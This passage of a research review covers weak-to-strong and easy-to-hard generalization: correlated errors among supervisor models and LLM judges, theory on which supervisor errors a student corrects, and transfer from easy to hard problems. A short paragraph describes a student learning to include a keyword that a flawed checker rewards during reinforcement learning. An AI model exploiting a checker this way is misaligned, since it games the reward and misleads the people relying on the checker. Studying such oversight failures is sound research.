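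Goel and colleagues calculated this score for 12 pairs of supervisor and student on 15 language tasks, before the student had trained on any weak labels. The more alike the two models were, the less the student gained from training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between the models. After controlling for that difference, a modest but statistically significant correlation of −0.35 remained. Goel and colleagues could not show that similarity causes the smaller gains, because they had no way to make a model less similar without harming its abilities.

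The weakly supervised students did not simply copy their supervisor, however. They were right 71.9% of the time on questions that the supervisor got wrong but the same strong model got right after training on correct labels.

Similarity between supervisor and student could become a bigger problem as developers use strong models to supervise other strong models. Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same tendency in newer models judging which of two replies was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

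Correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

By this formula, the three frontier judges are equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. A panel of ten judges built from smaller open models, with an average correlation of 0.21, is equivalent to 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a panel of nine that was equivalent to 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the 51, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there. A student trained on the panel's unanimous labels could learn to make the same mistake.

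Keeping only the labels that several supervisors agree on is therefore an unreliable safeguard. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried this with two weak supervisors on multiple-choice questions. Compared with randomly chosen labels, it raised the accuracy of the larger OLMo students by about two points but lowered that of the three largest Qwen students by about one point. Shared errors may explain the drop, but the supervisors may also agree more often on easy questions, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

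Mixing stronger and weaker judges looks more promising. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open ones. Adding five open judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independence did not always improve accuracy. On the main benchmark, the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate than the mixed panel, 93.3% against 91.5%. On a safety dataset, where the frontier judges were less accurate, the mixed panel scored higher, 71.3% against 68.0%.

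Shared errors also matter outside training, when a model has to decide whether to use an answer from another source. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), among sources with the same error rate, the worst is the one that tends to give the wrong answer that is already most plausible to the model.

### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

If students copy some errors and not others, the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best one to learn from. Li and Cai work this out for linear students, which copy only the errors they can represent. Suppose supervisor A has an average squared error of 5, of which a student can learn 1, and supervisor B has an error of 4, of which the student can learn 3. B is more accurate, but a student that could represent the true answers perfectly would end up with an error of 1 after learning from A and 3 after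 learning from B.

The same problem arises when a developer combines supervisors. If A's and B's errors are unrelated, weighting each supervisor in inverse proportion to its total error gives A a weight of 4/9 and B 5/9. The student's error is then about 1.12, which is worse than learning from A alone. Weighting in inverse proportion to only the errors the student can learn gives A a weight of 3/4 and lowers the student's error to 0.75. Li and Cai prove that weighting by overall accuracy can lead to any number of times more error than the best weighting, counting only the error beyond what the student would have had with correct labels.

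They also simulated a collection of supervisors and ranked them once by accuracy and once by their value to the student. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when the errors were spread evenly and 0.34 when they were structured. All their experiments used synthetic data, so they don't show how often the rankings diverge this much among real supervisors. Their students were also linear, whereas fine-tuning a whole language model can change which errors the student is able to represent.

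A developer also can't work out the best weights just by comparing the supervisors' answers. Li and Cai describe two worlds that look identical without correct labels, yet the first of two supervisors should get 5/8 of the weight in one world and 3/8 in the other. Disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ but not which errors they share, and the shared errors can change the best weights.

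A fairly small number of correct labels may be enough to identify the supervisors whose students would outperform them. In one simulation, Li and Cai counted how many correct labels they needed to do this for every supervisor at once, with at most a 10% chance of any mistake. When the supervisors were effectively duplicates, they needed about 100 to 110 labels, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When the supervisors were unrelated, the number rose from 175 labels for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

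### Predicting which errors a student will learn

The best predictor of copying is how easily a particular student can learn the supervisor's errors. The number of errors limits how much the student can lose by copying, but the actual loss depends on whether it can detect a pattern in the errors and whether its existing knowledge points towards a better answer.

The trust function of Uzunoğlu and colleagues uses the supervisor's internal state to predict where it goes wrong, which is one way to look for such patterns. On multiple-choice questions from datasets it had not trained on, the function scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one 92% of the time. Of the labels it selected, 98% were correct, although the supervisor got only about 53% of the test questions right. The supervisor's own confidence was a much poorer guide. A 13-billion-parameter student trained on the labels the supervisor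 was most confident in scored only 0.4 points higher than one trained on randomly chosen labels.

This shows that errors can be predictable enough to remove. It doesn't show that a student would have copied them, because the student doesn't see the supervisor's internal state. Developers can't read a human rater's internal state either, so they would need to predict errors from other clues, such as the type of question or how long the rater took.

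In mathematics, strong students overfit to wrong labels. But Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that discarding those labels can leave a poorer set of questions, which makes the student worse at hard problems. Their method improves both the labels and the questions, and it reached a PGR of 1 with some models.

Reinforcement learning makes learnable errors more dangerous because the student produces the answers that the supervisor judges. Suppose an automatic checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, at random. Right answers earn a reward 80% of the time and wrong ones 10%, so training still favors right answers, though it progresses more slowly. But if the checker accepts any wrong answer that contains a certain keyword, the student can learn to include the keyword. *Checking the Checkers* (2026)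 calls such an error exploitable when the student produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A mistake that affects very few answers at the start of training could affect most of them by the end.

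## What does theory say a student can and cannot correct?

Students correct some of their supervisors' mistakes and copy others. Mathematical models can help explain which, because in a simple enough model one can work out exactly which errors survive training. In most of these models, the student corrects errors because something stops it from reproducing its supervisor perfectly, and the part it fails to reproduce is mostly error. The models differ in what stops the student and in which errors are removed as a result.

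### When disagreement is a good sign

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove the simplest result. It applies to tasks where the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. Let $D(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, and let $w$ be the supervisor, $s$ the trained student and $t$ the truth. Under certain assumptions,

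$$D(s,t) \le D(w,t) - D(s,w)$$

The last term, the misfit, is how much the student still disagrees with its supervisor after training. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The proof treats every possible set of predictions as a point in space, with $D$ as the squared distance between points. The student can reach only some of these points. Charikar and colleagues assume that the truth is one of them, and that training finds the reachable point closest to the supervisor. They also assume that the reachable set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two reachable points is reachable too. The argument then takes three steps:

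1. Start at $s$ and move a small fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards $t$. Convexity makes the new point reachable, so it can't be closer to $w$ than $s$ is.
2. The squared distance from the new point to $w$ is $D(s,w) + 2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[(t-s)(s-w)] + \lambda^2 D(s,t)$. This has to be at least $D(s,w)$ however small $\lambda$ is, so the average $\mathbb{E}[(t-s)(s-w)]$ can't be negative.
3. The supervisor's error expands to $D(w,t) = D(s,t) + D(s,w) + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(t-s)(s-w)]$. The last term isn't negative, so $D(w,t) \ge D(s,t) + D(s,w)$, which rearranges to the result.

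This is Pythagoras's theorem for a triangle whose angle at $s$ is at least a right angle. The reachable set is convex when, for example, fine-tuning trains only a final linear layer on a frozen representation. In that case the student can also move directly away from the truth, so the average in step 2 is exactly zero and the student's error in the example is exactly 0.20.

The guarantee disappears if the student can fit its supervisor exactly. The closest point to the supervisor that the student can reach is then the supervisor itself, so the misfit is zero and the student's error is 0.30, the same as its supervisor's. A student that can imitate its supervisor perfectly can therefore gain nothing, even if it is far more capable.

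Disagreement is also a good sign only if the student can represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the worse one, the disagreement matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same thing happened when both models had little pretraining data, because the eight-layer network then learned a worse representation than the two-layer one and was effectively the weaker model.

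In tests on three datasets of molecular properties, the gain closely tracked the misfit, but the guarantee did not hold exactly. On one dataset, the best supervisor's error minus the misfit was 0.90, but its student's error was 1.07. A second theorem allows for such discrepancies by adding terms that shrink as the student's representation improves and the number of weak labels grows. Subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's error still identified the best student on that dataset, but a developer needs correct labels to know the supervisor's error.

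*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of several strong models. This adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

### Why a student might be unable to copy an error

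The misfit result assumes that the student cannot reproduce some of the supervisor's errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers a reason. In its example, the supervisor labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words could reproduce this rule perfectly and learn nothing else. A student built on a pretrained language model would find that harder, because the model represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways. If it learns that "a complete waste of time" is negative, it will tend to judge "an incredible waste of time" negative as well, although the rule labels it positive.

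The student can improve on the rule in two ways. In pseudolabel correction, it does better than the rule on reviews that the rule labelled. In coverage expansion, it does well on reviews that the rule left unlabelled. Both depend on reviews having neighbours, which are examples with nearly the same meaning, such as paraphrases. They also depend on the student usually giving neighbours the same answer.

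A student can correct its supervisor's mistakes only if enough of the mislabelled examples are neighbours of correctly labelled ones. For example, suppose the supervisor mislabels 20% of the positive reviews. Suppose also that any large group containing some share of the correctly labelled positive reviews has at least 0.8 times that share of the mislabelled ones as neighbours. A group containing 90% of the correctly labelled reviews then has at least 72% of the mislabelled ones as neighbours. If the student labels that 90% correctly and gives their neighbours the same answer, it is right about at least 72% of the mislabelled reviews. Its error on the positive reviews is therefore at most 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 28% = 13.6%, compared with the supervisor's 20%.

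Coverage expansion requires unlabelled examples to have enough correctly labelled neighbours. A student's mistakes on unlabelled reviews would then carry over to correctly labelled ones, where training penalises them. With the same factor of 0.8, a student that is wrong about 25% of the unlabelled reviews must also be wrong about at least 20% of the correctly labelled ones. If its error on the correctly labelled reviews is below 20%, its error on the unlabelled ones must be below 25%. Lang and colleagues get a tighter limit by also assuming that unlabelled examples have enough mislabelled neighbours.

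They tested this on real film reviews, with paraphrases as neighbours. Among negative reviews, the estimated factor was 0.85. The rule mislabelled 11% of the reviews it covered, while the student got 4% wrong in the worst of five runs. Among positive reviews, the factor was 0.50, and the student did slightly worse than the rule, with 35% wrong compared with 33%. Both results were within the theory's upper limits on the student's error, which were 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive ones. On reviews the rule had not labelled, the student got 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones wrong, well below the 50% expected from guessing. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small test, and estimating the factor required correct labels.

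Disagreement with the supervisor weakens Lang and colleagues' guarantee but strengthens the misfit result from Charikar and colleagues. This is because Lang and colleagues allow for any student, including one that rejects correct labels for no good reason. In the misfit result, the student has already fitted the labels as closely as it can, so any remaining disagreement comes from label errors it couldn't express.

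### Faint signals and missing ones

A supervisor whose answers are barely better than coin tosses can still train a highly accurate student. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a supervisor that is this weak because it learned from very few correct labels. The student can represent everything the supervisor can, and it fits every weak label exactly. With too few weak labels, the student also ends up guessing, but above a threshold its accuracy approaches 100% as the datasets grow. In some versions of the model, the same student would have failed if it had trained on the supervisor's small set of correct labels instead.

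A student can correct its supervisor's errors because the supervisor's rule depends weakly on the true feature, while its errors are spread over many irrelevant ones. The student's representation emphasises the true feature more strongly than the supervisor's does. Over many labels, the signal from the true feature accumulates while the errors remain spread out. The student still memorises the wrong labels, but mostly through features that have little effect on new examples, which is why statisticians call this benign overfitting. The worse the supervisor's features are, the more weak labels the student needs.

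The misfit result doesn't rule this out, even though the student here could match its supervisor perfectly. That result assumes the student finds the best fit over all possible examples. The student in this model has far fewer labels than features, so many rules fit its training data, and the one it learns is not its supervisor's. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise gives conditions, including weak enough regularization, under which a student can fit almost any labels nearly exactly. A perfect fit to the training labels therefore doesn't show that a student will repeat its supervisor's errors on new examples.

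A student is much less able to correct its supervisor's errors if the labels contain no information about the truth. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed and whose second layer is trained. A network's strength is its width, the number of units in the first layer. The supervisor has limited width and learns from correct answers as well as that width allows. The student is infinitely wide, starts from zero and learns only from the supervisor's answers.

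The true function can be described as a sum of low- and high-frequency components. A narrow supervisor reproduces the components within its frequency range, with some distortion, and misses the higher ones. The student learns the lower frequencies first. It does better than its supervisor if training stops after it has learned the components that matter but before it learns the supervisor's distortion, which lies mostly near the top of the supervisor's range. If training continues indefinitely, the student's error rises to match its supervisor's.

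If training stops at the right moment, a student's error can be as low as roughly the square of its supervisor's, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. A supervisor error of 0.01 could then become about 0.0001. No stopping time can do better than the square. A target with a single kind of note allows this best case if the note is within the supervisor's range. Some mixtures of notes rule it out, because the student starts to copy distortion in the lower notes just as it finishes learning the higher ones. In one such example, a supervisor error of 0.001 would become about 0.00001, which is ten times the square.

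No choice of when to stop training lets the student recover a part of the target that the supervisor couldn't represent. Oliveira and Paquette give an example in which the supervisor learns the main part of the target and misses a small part, so its error is small. Nearly all of that error comes from the missing part, and the best possible student reduces the error by at most a constant factor, however large the problem becomes. The student can still suppress what they call the supervisor's variance, the errors that depend on which random features the supervisor happened to get.

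So a supervisor that is nearly always close to right can be less useful to a student than one that is barely better than chance, if the first supervisor's labels leave out something the student needs and the second's contain all of it under heavy noise.

The student in this model has no pretraining, so it learns only from its supervisor's labels. A real language model may already have learned what those labels leave out. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses a pretrained student and proves that it can learn the task its supervisor specialises in while keeping what it knew about other tasks. On the supervised task, however, the supervisor's errors limit the guarantee. If the shop owner has never heard of records being lost when two people save at once, thousands of the owner's choices will not teach a model about the problem. The model has to know about it from pretraining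 and still use that knowledge after training.

### When the mix of examples changes

Errors that would otherwise average out can hurt the student's performance if the supervisor learned from a different mix of examples than the student sees. Liu, Dong and Lei found this in experiments with misleading image backgrounds, and their theory explains how a change in the mix can turn a gain into a loss.

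Their model has a majority group, such as waterbirds against water, and a minority group of exceptions. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the share of exceptions in the supervisor's training data and $\eta_u$ their share in the student's. Suppose that weak labels are plentiful, that the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, and that half of the test images are exceptions. Up to a common factor, the errors are then

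$$\text{supervisor} = p + (0.5-\eta_\ell)^2 M \qquad \text{student} = 1 + (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2 M$$

Here $p$ grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of the background, and $M$ measures how different the two groups look to the supervisor. If $p = 3$, $M = 50$ and the supervisor is trained on 40% exceptions, its error is 3 + 0.01 × 50 = 3.5. If the student's images also contain 40% exceptions, the student's error is only 1. If they contain 10%, its error is 1 + 0.09 × 50 = 5.5, which is worse than the supervisor's. Even unlimited weak labels would not help. Liu and colleagues show that, with these shares of 40% for the supervisor and 10% for the student, the student does worse than its supervisor whenever $M$ is more than 12.5 times $p - 1$.

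The remedy is the second round of training, on the student's most confident examples, that improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. It replaces the usual loss with

$$\frac{1-P^q}{q}$$

where $P$ is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. If the student gives a label a probability of 1%, the usual loss is 4.6. With $q = 0.7$, the new one is about 1.4, so a confident student comes under less pressure to accept a label that may well be wrong.

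Average accuracy rose by 4% to 12% in relative terms, depending on the dataset. Accuracy on the student's worst group rose by 21% for Waterbirds and by 4% and 8% for two other datasets. Both parts of the method contributed, but keeping only confident examples mattered more than the new loss when the supervisor had learned from biased data and the student's data was balanced. All three failures also occurred in that setting, and all involved the same vision model, MAE. The method is practical because it needs no information about which images are exceptions, but it relies on the student's confidence being a reasonable guide.

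### Does the student need an advantage?

Most of these models give the student some advantage over its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues, Wu and Sahai, and Liu and colleagues give the student a better representation, while Oliveira and Paquette give it greater width combined with early stopping. Other researchers credit regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. A student with stronger regularization can filter out noise that its supervisor learned.

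Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask whether the student needs any such advantage to outperform its supervisor. In their first model, the supervisor and student have the same features and the same training method, with no explicit regularization or early stopping. The supervisor learns from correct answers with noise added. The student learns from the supervisor's answers to new questions and can still outperform the supervisor.

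This happens because the student sees fewer answers than there are features, so it can't reconstruct its supervisor's whole rule and keeps only parts of it. If the true value of some quantity is 1 and the student keeps half of the supervisor's estimate, an estimate of 3 becomes 1.5, which is closer to the truth, but an estimate of 1.1 becomes 0.55, which is further away. The student improves on the supervisor overall if it mostly loses the parts of the rule where the supervisor's errors outweigh the signal. This requires some features to vary more than others, because the student tends to retain what it learns about the more variable ones. If all features vary equally, the student loses signal and error in the same proportion and never improves on the supervisor.

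Once the student has at least as many answers as features, it reproduces its supervisor exactly, so the gain is zero. Very few answers can also hurt, because the student loses too much signal. The best number of answers depends on the noise and on how unevenly the features vary, and in some cases two separate ranges work. Zeinalpour and Najafi also study a student with more features than its supervisor. In that case, whichever is scarcer, answers or features, determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out.

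These results suggest that a student improves because something keeps it from copying its supervisor, and that a better representation is only one thing that can do this. They also explain why more weak labels can help in one model and do harm in another. Wu and Sahai's student always has far fewer labels than features, so it never gets close to copying its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to language model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding supervisor-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's gain, even when the student was much more capable than its supervisor. That fits the theory, although the experiments don't test the mechanism directly.

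Still, the student in the first model only removes noise. It ends up with part of its supervisor's rule, so it could not supply knowledge the supervisor lacks without an advantage from somewhere else, such as pretraining.

### The limits of refining labels

If the student has useful knowledge of its own, a developer can use it to improve the labels before training. In label refinement, the student sees the weak supervisor's answers and writes new ones, which are then used for training. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in their theoretical model, both refinement and ordinary training on weak labels leave an error that more data cannot remove.

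One analysis treats a pretrained model as a mixture of hidden concepts, such as different personas. The weak answers show which persona the developer wants, but the supervisor imitates it imperfectly. Training directly on those answers teaches the student both the persona and the supervisor's flaws. Refinement, in which the strong model rewrites the answers before training on them, avoids many of these flaws, but the model first has to infer the persona from the weak answers. If it infers the wrong one 10% of the time, about 10% of the refined answers will come from the wrong persona, whether it refines a thousand answers or a million.

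An idealised alternative avoids both problems. It groups the strong model's own answers by persona, finds the group that most resembles the weak answers, and trains the student on that group. The weak answers are used only to choose the persona, so all the training content comes from the strong model. This requires the personas to be distinct enough to separate, and the weak answers to be closer to the right persona than to any other. Somerstep and colleagues describe the procedure as impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

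They tested a simple version with GPT-4o-mini as the student and four smaller models as supervisors. Training on weak answers lowered the student's accuracy. Refinement preserved its accuracy but only partly taught it the persona, while the idealised procedure preserved accuracy and taught the persona. The test was small, and a persona is much easier to recognise than, say, sound reasoning.

The result also does not indicate how large the remaining error is in practice. But Wen and colleagues' automated methods, which also corrected weak labels, worked far less well where the strong model's initial preferences were poor or hard to elicit. This is expected if refinement depends on the strong model recognising the right concept.

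### What the models leave out

Like Li and Cai's analysis, most of the proofs concern linear models or networks in which only the last layer is trained, not the fine-tuning of a whole language model. Several results hold only as the number of features or examples goes to infinity, so they can show that a student's error eventually vanishes without giving a useful estimate of the error with 10,000 labels. In all the proofs, the student outputs a number or a category, so none covers a student that writes a million lines of code in which one hidden mistake ruins the rest.

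The students also have no aim other than fitting the labels, so they disagree with the supervisor only where their features, data or training time limit the fit. The misfit guarantee depends on this, because its proof requires the student to be as close to its supervisor as it can get. If a student disagreed because it had some other aim, the same misfit of 0.10 could mean that its error had risen from 0.30 instead of falling to 0.20.

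## Does training on easy problems carry over to hard ones?

A developer worried about a supervisor's mistakes could train the student only on problems the supervisor can label correctly, and rely on easy-to-hard generalization for the rest. This removes the wrong labels, but the student will then face problems harder than any it trained on.

The supervisor described earlier gets exactly the longest 2,000 of 10,000 questions wrong. If the developer discards those questions, the remaining 8,000 labels are all correct. But they fit the false rule as well as the true one, because the false rule only reverses the answers to long questions. Discarding the long questions therefore stops the labels from favouring the false rule, but doesn't make them favour the true one. How the student answers long questions then depends on what it learned in pretraining and on which rule it finds easier to learn.

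### The case for optimism

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that pretrained models often choose well. They compared three scores on hard test questions: the model's score with no training examples, its score after training on easy questions, and its score after training on hard ones. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

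$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

If a student scores 50% untrained, 58% after training on easy problems and 60% after training on hard ones, the SGR is 0.8. Unlike PGR, SGR counts only improvement over the student's untrained score.

Difficulty has no single definition, so Hase and colleagues used seven measures of it. Six reflect what people find hard: school grade, expert rating, the type of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how poorly a group of smaller models predicts the answer. The measures agreed only weakly, but models did worse on questions that were hard by any of them.

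The tests covered school science, science and mathematics at high school and college level, trivia that requires combining several facts, and arithmetic word problems. The researchers tried putting eight to ten solved examples in the prompt, training a linear classifier on the model's internal representations, and lightly fine-tuning the model on 160 examples. With examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70B's SGR was between 0.7 and 1 on every dataset. For college questions, training on high school questions worked almost as well as training on college questions.

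The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On the same college questions, SGR was 0.74 with eighth-grade science examples and 0.57 with third-grade ones. Even 0.57 is impressive, because third-grade science covers almost none of the material in college physics questions. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples elicited knowledge the model already had, and they don't claim that it learned new skills.

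Some of these estimates are very uncertain. SGR was 0.96 ± 0.10 for school science by grade level, but 0.97 ± 0.59 for college questions and 0.72 ± 0.93 for trivia. The trivia range includes both no benefit and full recovery. The test sets and the gaps were both small, and SGR, like PGR, becomes imprecise when it divides by a small gap. Across high school and college questions together, ten examples raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%.

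Training on easy data can even work better than training on hard data when hard labels are unreliable. In one test on the high school and college questions, Hase and colleagues assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. Training on easy data gave better results on hard questions once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

### Training a judge instead of a solver

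A model trained only on easy problems might recognise a good solution to a hard problem even if it could rarely write one. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained a solver and an evaluator on levels 1 to 3, then tested them on all five levels. The evaluator scores each step of a solution and, in some versions, the final answer.

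The solver writes many solutions to a problem, and each solution votes for its answer with a weight equal to the evaluator's score. Suppose six of ten solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.1 each, while the other four give 15 and score 0.3 each. A simple majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 1.2 to 0.6.

With 34-billion-parameter models and 1,024 solutions per problem, the weighted vote reached 52.5% on a 500-problem test. Simple majorities among 256 solutions reached at most 46.0% for solvers trained on easy problems. The evaluator's advantage was larger on the hard levels than on the easy ones. In programming, using an evaluator trained on introductory problems to choose the best of 16 attempts also raised the larger solver's success on interview-level problems from 6.0% to 10.7%.

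An evaluator trained on easy problems may carry over to hard ones better than a solver does, because checking is often easier than solving. A long proof can consist of steps that each resemble a step in some easy problem, so an evaluator that recognises a false step in easy work can often recognise one in hard work, while a solver has to find the whole sequence of steps. This advantage disappears if the decisive step is of a kind that no easy problem contains.

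Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the solver could train on hard problems without anyone supplying the answers. A 7-billion-parameter solver's overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. But most of the gain was on the easy levels, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% (23 more problems solved). On the hard levels it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0% (3 more). Another training method reached the same scores using only easy problems, so training on the hard ones may have contributed very little.

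The evaluator probably helped more in voting than in reinforcement learning because voting only requires picking out a correct solution already among a thousand attempts, while reinforcement learning has to make the solver likely to find one on the first attempt.

### Hard for people or hard for models?

Burns and colleagues had already found a less encouraging result in chess. Puzzles on the website Lichess have Elo ratings, which rise when people fail to solve them. The researchers fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1300. Fine-tuning improved the models' performance on average, and often on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, it made no difference or made them slightly worse. The supervisor's errors can't explain this, because every label was correct.

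Chess puzzle ratings measure how hard it is for people to find the full sequence of moves, but the models had to find only the first move. For some language tasks, Burns and colleagues instead rated each question by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. They varied the maximum difficulty of the training questions while keeping the number of training examples fixed. Including harder questions generally raised accuracy, although large models often did well when trained only on easy ones.

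The most thorough re-examination takes this approach much further. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated questions using the answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset. They borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability, $\theta$, and each question's difficulty, $\beta$, so that the chance of a correct answer is

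$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. Fitting all the answers at once places every question on the same scale.

The researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten groups of increasing difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on neighbouring groups. The gain shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before fine-tuning. On a broad set of exam questions, for example, a model trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups, but its performance fell quickly from the middle of the scale onwards. Seven models from two families showed broadly the same pattern.

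Human measures of difficulty poorly predict how hard a question is for a model. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in one mathematics dataset and −0.08 in another. A set of questions that people consider hard can therefore include many that are easy for a model, which would make easy-to-hard generalization look better than it is. This probably explains part of the earlier optimism, including some of Hase and colleagues' results.

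Kordi and colleagues compare each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, not with one trained on other questions from the difficulty group being tested. Without that second comparison, a small gain on the hardest group could mean either that easy training carries over poorly or that no small training set would have helped. Their models had also been trained to follow instructions beforehand, which may have left less knowledge to elicit than in the base model that Hase and colleagues mainly used. On school science, training on any group made almost no difference.

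A developer who relies on human supervisors has to consider both what people find hard, which determines the available labels, and what the model finds hard, which determines how far it has to generalize. Training on easy problems is safest when the harder problems are difficult for people to label but not for the student to solve. When they are difficult for both, later evidence has not supported the early optimism about this approach well.

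### More of the same, or a new skill

Neither kind of difficulty rating distinguishes problems that take more work from problems that take a new idea. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *OMEGA*. They generated mathematics problems from templates, used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter models on the simpler ones, and tested the models on three kinds of harder problem.

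Some test problems needed the same method at a larger scale, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure instead of an eight-sided one. Training on the two lowest levels often helped on these problems. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the levels used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. The benefit also faded as problems got further above the training levels. For greatest common divisors, training on the two lowest levels raised accuracy at level 3 only from 6% to 10%, and accuracy at level 5 was just 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

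Other problems combined two skills that the model had been trained on separately. Training raised its scores on the separate skills, in one case by nearly 70 points, but usually raised its scores on the combined problems by only a few points. A model trained on both greatest common divisors and finding polynomial roots got no better at finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

The last kind needed a different method. In training, a model might count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by working through the cases. The test problem is to count the words of length $n$ when there are $n-1$ copies of each of three letters. Working through the cases soon becomes impractical as $n$ grows, but the model could instead count all $3^n$ words and subtract the three that use a single letter throughout. For $n = 10$, that gives 59,049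 − 3 = 59,046. Accuracy on these problems mostly stayed near zero after training. In one case it fell from 70% to 40% even though accuracy on the familiar problems rose by 56 points, apparently because practising the old method had made the model less likely to use a better one.

### Learning to combine skills

Models seem able to learn to combine skills, but practising the skills separately is a poor way to teach them to do so. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to update data structures, such as lists and search trees. One group practised single operations, such as inserting a number, and the other practised sequences of operations. Practice on sequences improved both single operations and longer sequences. Practice on single operations did little for sequences, especially when the model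 had to switch between inserting and deleting. When separate branches of work had to be merged at the end, the scores of models trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero, although these models performed the individual operations nearly perfectly.

Other experiments had similar results. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models had to apply several functions in a row. Reinforcement learning on chains of three functions raised accuracy on unfamiliar chains by 37.8 points, compared with 10.0 points for training on single functions. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69% on problems with three parts, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems.

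Easy problems can prepare a student for harder ones if the easy problems already require combining skills, but the structure of the problem also matters. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning carried over to games with more numbers and to unfamiliar arrangements of the calculation, but certain lopsided arrangements remained difficult.

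How well training carries over also depends on the training method. He and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on worked solutions did well on problems of the lengths it had trained on but much worse on longer ones, while reinforcement learning carried over further. Kordi and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on given answers, so their results may understate what reinforcement learning on easy problems can achieve. Reinforcement learning is also practical here, because the supervisor can reliably check answers to easy problems.

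Some easy-to-hard methods don't test whether training on easy problems carries over to hard ones, because they train on the hard ones too. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, start with easy tasks and gradually phase them out in favour of hard ones. This can make learning more efficient, but someone or something still has to check the model's work on the hard tasks.

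### When the student has the skill but stops using it

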